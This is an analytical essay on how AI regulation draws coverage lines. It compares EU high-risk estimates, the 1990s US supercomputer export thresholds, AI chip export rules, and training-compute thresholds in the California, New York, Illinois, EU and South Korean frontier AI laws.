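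*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer study by the institute, looked at 628 German AI startups. Its researchers could not classify 69 of them. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk.

| Estimate | What it counts | High-risk share | Range if every unclear case is low-risk or high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | AI systems | 5–15% | – |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 business AI systems | 18% | 18–58% |
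| appliedAI Institute for Europe, after the Act took effect | 628 startups | 25.4% | 23–34% |

The startup figure does not contradict the Commission's estimate, because the researchers classified only each startup's highest-risk use of AI. Suppose 100 startups have four AI systems each, and 25 of those startups have one high-risk system. Then 25% of the startups have a high-risk system, but only about 6% of the systems (25 of 400) are high-risk. The Commission's estimate could be right about systems and still be a poor guide to how many companies must comply.

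The share of unclear cases fell from 40% in the first study to 11% in the second. This may be because the final text is clearer than the drafts, but the two studies also used different samples and methods. Some of the uncertainty in 2023 came from missing information about systems rather than from the wording. Researchers could separate these two causes by giving several lawyers the same full description of each unclear system. Any remaining disagreement would come from the wording.

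The 2023 results are also out of date because the review did not take into account Article 6(3) of the final Act, which exempts systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. This should lower the high-risk share. As in New York, the company makes the first judgement about whether the exemption applies.

As Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) explains, the Commission's first draft guidelines on the high-risk category give examples to help companies classify their systems, but they do not change the law. The July 2026 amendments delayed the rules for most listed uses until December 2027, so the EU has no compliance to measure yet, and the low number of companies following the high-risk rules does not show how many the definition covers. Once the rules apply, providers will have to register most listed systems in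 an EU database, which will give the first count to compare with the estimates.

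## What happened when export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed?

From 1991 to 2006 the US Commerce Department used one measure of a computer's speed to decide which machines needed an export licence. This is the closest precedent for a compute threshold. It also has a complete history, whereas nobody has yet had to comply with the EU's high-risk rules. Between January 1996 and March 2002 the department raised the threshold for countries such as China and Russia from 7,000 to 190,000 units, mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

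The controls were meant to keep powerful computers out of foreign weapons programmes. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing said countries that do not test nuclear weapons can use such machines to simulate tests and maintain their stockpiles.

### How the measure worked

The controls measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which then ran the controls, describes the calculation. The manufacturer works out the speed of each arithmetic unit in the machine, adjusts it for the length of the numbers the unit handles, and combines the results into one score.

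For a unit that handles only whole numbers, the score in MTOPS is 1/(3t), where t is the time in microseconds that one addition takes. A unit that needs 0.01 microseconds performs 100 million additions a second, but its score is only 33 MTOPS before the adjustment for number length. An exporter could calculate the score from the machine's design without running a program. Real performance could differ from the score by a factor of two.

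### From 195 to 190,000

In the early 1990s the department defined a supercomputer as any machine of 195 MTOPS or more. In September 1993 the Clinton administration decided to raise the threshold to 2,000, the figure industry lobbyists had asked for, according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. The government first had to agree on the number with Japan, its partner in controlling supercomputers, and the two countries settled on 1,500.

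The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) dropped the word "supercomputer" and sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy any machine, while countries such as Iran and North Korea, in tier 4, could buy almost nothing. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table shows the tier 3 threshold from 1996 onwards.

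| Rule | Buyers | Line (MTOPS) | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Nearly all countries | 195 | – |
| February 1994 | Nearly all countries | 1,500 | Agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | Tier 3 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military | Machines up to 7,000 would be widely available within two years |
| August 1999 | Tier 3 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from January 2000 | Rapid change in computing; machines up to 6,500 were too common to control |
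| March 2000 | Tier 3 | 20,000 civilian; 12,500 military from August 2000 | Faster microprocessors; machines up to 12,500 were widely available |
| October 2000 | Tier 3 | 28,000 for both | Machines up to 28,000 were widely available |
| January 2001 | Tier 3 | 85,000 | Rapid advances in computing |
| March 2002 | Tier 3 | 190,000 | Widespread availability |

The separate military threshold ended in October 2000. It had been based on a judgement that eight-processor machines were harder to find or assemble than four-processor ones, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) explains that agencies no longer believed this. Exports to known weapons programmes still needed a licence at any of these levels.

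The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) tripled the speed threshold. The same revision merged country tiers 1 and 2, according to the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002), so much of the world no longer faced any limit. The Federal Register notice (2002) explains the rise to 190,000 by referring to the general availability of computers. The report to Congress was more specific, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*, which says officials expected machines with 32 Intel Itanium processors to become widely available in early 2002.

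The doubling time depends on which rows one compares. The threshold rose from 195 in February 1994 to 190,000 in March 2002, doubling about every ten months, but the earlier figure defined a supercomputer for nearly every destination, while the later one applied only to tier 3. The civilian threshold for tier 3 is a fairer comparison. It rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling every 15 months. The tier 3 threshold for military buyers started at 2,000 and doubled every 11 months.

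The 15-month figure averages over a sudden change of pace. Until August 1999, the civilian line was rising so slowly that it would have taken more than four years to double. After that, it doubled about every eight months. Computers had been getting faster throughout, so much of the later rise came from the department catching up.

### What Congress did in 1997

Congress intervened after exporters shipped American computers to China and Russia without licenses. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that 17 machines reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

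A defence authorization act of November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Defense, Energy and State departments had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to check on each machine after delivery. The President had to give Congress a list of every export above 2,000 MTOPS since January 1996. To raise the notification level, the President had to send Congress a justification and then wait 180 days.

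The waiting period delayed the notification level but not the civilian licence line, so the notification level lagged behind. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the civilian line to 12,300 immediately, in August 1999. The notification level did not reach 6,500 until 23 January 2000, nine days before the President announced the next round of increases. According to the Federal Register (2000), it reached 12,500 on 14 August, eleven days after the President had announced an increase to 28,000. In the meantime, exporters had to report many machines that they could ship without a licence. The department tied the military line to the same dates as the notification level, so military buyers had to wait. By 2001 the waiting period was down to 60 days.

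### Why the line kept moving

Officials set the threshold by forecasting what manufacturers were about to sell, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, at least twice the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1994. The industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn, a four-processor machine of about 24,000, and an eight-processor machine of 26,000 in early 2001. Officials set the threshold at 28,000, just above the last of these. By March 2002, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2002), the department was easing licensing for single processors of up to 12,000 MTOPS.

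This method made some sense, since refusing to sell a machine that anyone can buy elsewhere achieves little. But it meant that the threshold was set by what was on the market and no longer by the danger. In 1996 the department had found that computers at and above 10,000 MTOPS had a significant number of strategic uses, and the next revision raised the threshold past that level. The 1997 Act required the President to address all military uses at each new level, but the August 2000 report addressed only 22. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had found 172 that ran on machines up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of those, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change had freed for civilian buyers.

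Clusters, which link many ordinary computers to work on one task, caused a deeper problem. Adjusting the line could not fix it, because the line applied to one machine at a time. By May 1999, advisers to the Commerce Department knew of clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the line that the government chose the following year. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had built a cluster from ordinary computers. Linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and none of them needed a licence.

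The measure also ranked individual machines badly. It depended mainly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data moved between processor and memory. By 2000, government experts and manufacturers agreed that the measure was no longer valid.

### The new measure of 2006

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to replace the old measure with adjusted peak performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the renamed export office, adopted the new measure in April 2006 through *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The Federal Register notice (2006) explains that the old score was hard to calculate and had significant shortcomings in ranking computers, and that clusters of ordinary parts kept growing.

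The new formula multiplies each processor's peak speed on 64-bit numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. A vector machine with a peak of one trillion operations per second scores 0.9 "weighted teraflops", and an ordinary machine with the same peak scores 0.3. The licence threshold was initially 0.75, so an ordinary machine could have three times the peak speed of a vector machine before it needed a licence. According to GAO (2006), the President argued that the formula better separated special-order supercomputers from commercial systems. The change was also another series break, because the old and new scores rank machines differently.

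Governments soon had to raise the new limit too. They agreed to do so in December 2009, according to the official rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### Did the controls buy time?

The best evidence that the controls limited access to fast computers dates from 1998. GAO found that subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the overseas market and had to follow US rules. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls, and computers built in Russia, China and India seemed to have limited capability. A tier 3 buyer therefore could not easily get a machine above 2,000 MTOPS from a foreign supplier without restrictions. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony from the same year, adds that American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign rivals in tier 3 countries.

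A 1998 Energy Department study concluded that such machines could help China's nuclear programme more than any other country's, particularly under a ban on nuclear testing. It also found that a new nuclear state could design simple weapons on personal computers, so the controls did not prevent this.

Clusters were imperfect substitutes. They took a lot of labour to run, and some problems cannot be split into parts for many computers to solve at once. Specialised vector machines handled those problems better, and the industry sold only about 300 a year, few enough to track.

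According to an analysis at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". The rule also came to cover few exports, judging by the number of licences. The department issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997, after the first big increase in the speed threshold. In fiscal 2005 it approved 13 applications for high-performance computers and refused none for tier 3. These counts may not use identical categories, but the decline is clear. Industry argued that the restrictions only hurt American sales (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

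The controls probably delayed access to the fastest complete machines in the mid-1990s, and to vector machines for longer. By 2000 they did little to limit the total computing power that a determined government could assemble. Nobody measured the delay. GAO recommended in 1998 that the Defense Department assess how countries of concern used these computers, but the department had not done so by 2000. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO was still asking for a more thorough analysis after the speed threshold had reached 190,000.

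### Speed limits for AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to China based on their speed. A chip needed a licence if its processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence.

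Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing performance but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. It did the same with its faster H100, selling a version called the H800 in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the department brought both chips under the controls by dropping the link speed test. It kept the limit of 4,800 on a chip's score, now called "total processing performance", and added a test of performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test addresses a trick much like clustering. A designer could cut an 800-square-millimetre chip that scores 6,000 into two halves that score 3,000 each. Both halves would fall below the 4,800 limit, but their density would still be 7.5. The 2023 rule required a licence for any chip that scored at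 least 1,600 and had a density of 5.92 or more, so both halves would need one. Looser density limits, with a notification procedure, applied to a band of chips below that.

| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link (GB/s) | Density | Caught in October 2022? | Caught in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
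| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No |

The H20 came next, with a score just under 2,400 and a density just under 3.2, two of the lower band's cut-offs. Nvidia lowered the density by giving a large chip the speed of a small one, which is expensive. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which helps when a trained model answers users. The rule did not limit memory speed, an omission that had also weakened MTOPS. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, then said in July that it would grant licences.

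Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, also reached the threshold with a score of about 5,300, and the company made a slower version for China. In January 2026 the department began to consider licence applications for exports to China case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory below a set speed.

By then many foreign companies could rent restricted chips without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to export such chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the data centre will supply a "significant volume of computing power" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau's accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents this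 as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on shipments. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but exempts sales to American-owned companies if the exporter reports them. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. That rule would have controlled exports of the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the regulations briefly contained limits on both machine speed and training compute.

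### A fast machine and a long training run

Developers can get around a limit on the speed of one machine by linking many slower ones, but this does not get them around a limit on training compute, which applies to the total number of operations. At full speed, 10,000 A100s would need about 371 days to perform 10^26 operations. A developer using 100,000 chips, each a third as fast, would perform the same number of operations in about 111 days. Splitting the work into smaller pieces or spreading it over more time would not avoid the limit either, provided the law counts all of it.

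The number of operations used to train a model is harder to check. An exporter can calculate the rating of a computer or chip from its design, and an official can compare that rating with the limit before the product leaves the country. A training run involves no shipment, so regulators depend on records from the developer or the company that rents out the chips, and on a rule about which operations count as training.

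Exceeding an export limit also has different consequences from exceeding a training threshold. An exporter may lose the sale, so manufacturers have a strong reason to lobby for a higher limit or design a product just below it. A developer can usually go ahead but takes on extra duties, such as testing and reporting, and staying just under the threshold usually means a weaker model.

Export officials usually raised the speed threshold because faster computers had become widely available, and there is no point in denying a foreign army a computer it can easily buy elsewhere. That reason does not apply to safety laws. If a hundred firms can build a model that helps people make weapons, the government has more reason to require tests than when only three could. It may still want to raise a training threshold if models at that level turn out to be harmless, but it would need evidence about what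 those models can do. Export officials raised their threshold six times between 1996 and 2002 without gathering the equivalent evidence about military uses.

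## How do frontier AI laws use training compute to decide who is covered?

Laws on the most advanced AI models count the operations in a whole training run, whereas the old export controls rated the speed of a single machine. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, and 10^25 in the EU, where a developer that crosses it can still argue that its model should be exempt from the stricter rules. The three American states then use a developer's revenue to decide how many duties it has. California's and South Korea's laws took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

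### Estimating a training run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes each token using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore:

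training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU threshold of 10^25. If the developer then does reinforcement learning that adds 30% to this compute, the total rises to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

The formula doesn't fit reinforcement learning well, because the model generates many answers and learns from only some of them. Suppose it generates 10.5 trillion tokens and the developer trains it on the best 1 trillion. Generating takes two operations per parameter for each token, so it uses 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the selected answers uses 0.6 × 10^24, and the two together make up the extra 30%. A developer that left out the generation would report 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the EU threshold.

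Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the smaller parameter count and 6 × 10^25 with the larger one. The smaller count is correct because idle parameters require no computation.

A developer can check its estimate of training compute against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 26 days to perform 9 × 10^24 operations.

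The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, so the margin of error can determine whether a model near the threshold is reported as above or below it.

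### From an executive order to a California law

The 10^26 figure began as a placeholder in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed test, the order required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, according to LawAI. The president revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule.

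California legislators had already borrowed the 10^26-operation threshold for SB 1047, a 2024 bill. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if it used less computing. After developers and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the assembly replaced that clause with a cost test. The final text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024), required a covered model to use more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing at market prices.

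The cost test would have changed little at first, but it would have exempted models as computing got cheaper. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40% of peak speed. At $2 an hour this costs $140 million, so the model would be covered, but it would be exempt if the price fell to $1.40 an hour, because training would then cost $98 million.

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

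Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes very different duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents.

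### How SB 53 narrowed in drafting

During 2025, the dollar threshold in SB 53 changed from a measure of training compute to a measure of revenue. The early text, which dealt mainly with whistleblowers, covered developers that had used at least $100 million worth of computing to train a foundation model. By July, the bill required safety frameworks from any developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and annual outside audits starting in 2030. The version that passed in September dropped the audits and required frameworks only from developers whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

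*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) still requires smaller frontier developers to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. The legislature explained in its findings that it wanted to track frontier AI development without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

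The law also covers fewer types of model. A frontier model must be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on DNA sequences would probably fail that test however much computing it used. The 2023 order would have covered it above 10^23 operations, but legislators dropped that threshold, the only one written for a particular danger.

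### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a wider definition than California's. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the act covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered smaller models that developers trained on the outputs of those models, a technique called knowledge distillation.

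Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes. A law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, dates the final amendment to 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause, and replaced a test of spending on computing with California's $500 million revenue test.

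Removing the distillation clause matters more than the other changes. The 100-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $13 million to train at the $2 hourly price. The original act counted distilled models that cost more than $5 million as frontier models, so it would have covered this one if its developer had trained it on a frontier model's outputs. Under the amended act, the model falls 91% short of the compute threshold.

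The amended law is stricter than California's in other ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the new state office. Colleges and universities are exempt when they do academic research.

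Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. The law uses the same two thresholds as the California and New York laws, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that it is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit requirement starts in 2028.

Several federal bills also use the 10^26 threshold. One from 2025 would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June 2026, excludes developers with annual revenue of $50 million or less, even if their models exceed the threshold.

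In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose coverage test combines revenue with spending on AI development. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it regulates. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

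### The EU's three numbers

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for models to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this test, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that, exceptionally, the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof and the Commission can reject its arguments.

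The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users. The American state laws don't cover a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, whatever it can do. The EU can therefore regulate a dangerous model trained with little compute, but developers are less certain whether their models will be designated.

A much lower figure, 10^23 operations, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. Developers of models above it normally have to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The figure is only a marker, because the model must also be able to generate text, speech, images or video and do a wide range of tasks. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even at 10^24. By the formula, a model with one billion parameters would reach the marker at about 17 trillion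 tokens. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission compared the marker with eight existing models of 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which had used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects this rule to exclude most fine-tuning. If training the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, a company could use up to 10^25 to modify it without becoming a provider. If the company doesn't know the original total, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

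SB 1047 had set its fine-tuning threshold at 30% of 10^26, close to the EU's one-third. Both rules apply to each company's modification separately. Three companies could therefore modify the same model in turn, each adding 30% of the original compute, and nearly double its total without any of them exceeding the EU's threshold.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. An enforcement decree applies the Act's safety duties to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 operations. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The compute threshold is the same as in the American states, but South Korea does not add a revenue test.

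### What each law counts

The table sets out the rules for the most advanced models. "California's list" means the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

| Law or bill | Compute line | What counts towards it | Company test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Training, without further detail | None | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government |
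| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million | Training, with a separate line for fine-tuning | None | Take reasonable care, be able to shut the model down, hire an annual auditor |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | California's list | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | California's list | Same as SB 53 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours, file a disclosure statement |
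| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | California's list | Same as SB 53 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours, hire an annual auditor from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, rebuttable | All computing meant to improve the model before release, including synthetic data | None | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Cumulative training compute | None | Assess and reduce risks, report the results |
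| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10^26 | Close to California's list | Revenue above $50 million to be covered, above $500 million to be "large" | Publish a framework, undergo outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Close to California's list | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Publish a framework, hire an annual auditor, and for the largest firms undergo continuing outside assessment |

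The clearest difference is in the treatment of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Recital 111 of the EU Act counts the compute used to generate it. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model first has a 400-billion-parameter model write 2 trillion tokens of its training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25, above the EU threshold even without reinforcement learning. California's list does not mention synthetic data. A developer there could argue that generating the text was separate from training, and a regulator could answer that it was part of the "original training run".

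The EU also counts more compute for distilled models. According to Technology's Legal Edge, its guidelines include the original model's compute in the distilled model's total. They do the same for a quantised model, which stores its parameters as less precise numbers so that it costs less to run. The American state laws count only the distilled model's own training, now that New York has dropped its distillation clause.

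The American laws have a gap for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more. The modified model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, so it appears to be a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach the threshold, and neither company has done so. No developer would then have duties under the law for that model.

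An amendment in the Illinois General Assembly released the original developer from responsibility for versions of its model modified by an unrelated third party, and covered the third party only if it met the definition itself. The engrossed text of the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits that clause.

The FRONTIER Act also has a drafting problem. It counts the computing used for any "substantial modification", but defines that term as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights (parameters) or adding a feature. Such changes may need almost no computing.

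### Revenue and spending tests

Among developers that have crossed the compute threshold, the company test determines which face the heavier duties. Suppose three firms have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Firm | Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | State laws | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with few customers | $40 million | $3 billion | Lighter duties | Not covered | Large |
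| Industrial group with a small AI division | $2 billion | $400 million | Large | Large | Lighter duties |
| Leading AI company | $20 billion | $30 billion | Large | Large | Very large |

Revenue is a poor measure of how advanced a developer is. The research lab spends more than seven times as much on AI as the industrial group, yet it has fewer duties under the state laws and none under the June draft. The FRONTIER Act reverses their positions because its "large" tier requires at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years and revenue above $50 million. Its "very large" tier requires $10 billion of spending and revenue above $5 billion.

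One advantage of revenue is that accountants already measure it. "AI-related development expenditures" is a new quantity, and a company could lower it by recording an engineer's salary under another heading. A revenue test also makes sense if its purpose is to spare firms that can't afford compliance staff, but that is a better reason to cover the industrial group than to exempt the well-funded lab.

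### Why legislators chose compute

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on all three criteria.

Developers know a model's training compute early, because they have to choose the model's size and the amount of data before they can reserve chips, and the basic formula needs only those two numbers. Capability can be tested only after the model exists, when the risks of theft and internal misuse may already have begun. SB 53 relies on this early knowledge of compute to cover anyone who has started training a model and intends to exceed the threshold.

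Training compute also combines two other measures that legislators could have used, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as training one with 500 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. A limit on parameters or data alone could cover one of these models but not the other. LawAI reports that compute is often considered the best proxy of the three, partly because it tracks performance most closely.

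Checking a developer's training compute takes little work, since a cloud company's invoices can confirm most of the hardware records that an auditor needs. By comparison, testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists, access to the model and weeks of work, and testers may still disagree about the result. The compute check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because there are no invoices from an outside supplier. It is also harder when training includes a lot of reinforcement learning, because the auditor must decide which computing jobs were part of training the model and which were experiments.

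Training compute does not measure danger, and newer training methods have weakened its link with capability. The strongest defence of using it as a threshold is that the American state laws impose light requirements. A developer that accidentally exceeds the threshold with a harmless model has to publish documents and report incidents, which is far less burdensome than a ban. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

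The argument is weaker when a law grants stronger powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or use for up to 90 days at a time, but only after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order of up to 45 days would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would be covered because of its training compute, but the Secretary would need evidence about the model itself to justify a suspension.

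## Has the compute line caught the models it was meant to catch?

The EU's threshold has been too low and California's too high. By mid-2025 about 33 models had passed the EU's 10^25 operations, and some of them were already unremarkable. Far fewer seem to have passed California's 10^26. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some at the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations.

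### Thirty-three models from twelve developers

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their models, so the counts come from outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, searched for every publicly known model trained with at least 10^25 operations and had found 33 by about the middle of 2025. The first was GPT-4, one of four from 2023. Another 17 date from 2024 and 12 from the first half of 2025.

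Epoch put only two of the 33 models above 10^26. It estimated xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. Even if that estimate were four times too high, Grok-3 would still be over California's line. Epoch put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but thought the true figure could be between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. It has since listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is therefore wrong to say that no model met the threshold when the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and that the line was several orders of magnitude above existing runs.

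The 10^25 line can also miss a model that performs as well as one it catches. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3, released five months later, used about 3.3 × 10^24 and did as well or better on most standard tests. The presumption does not apply to V3, though the European Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk.

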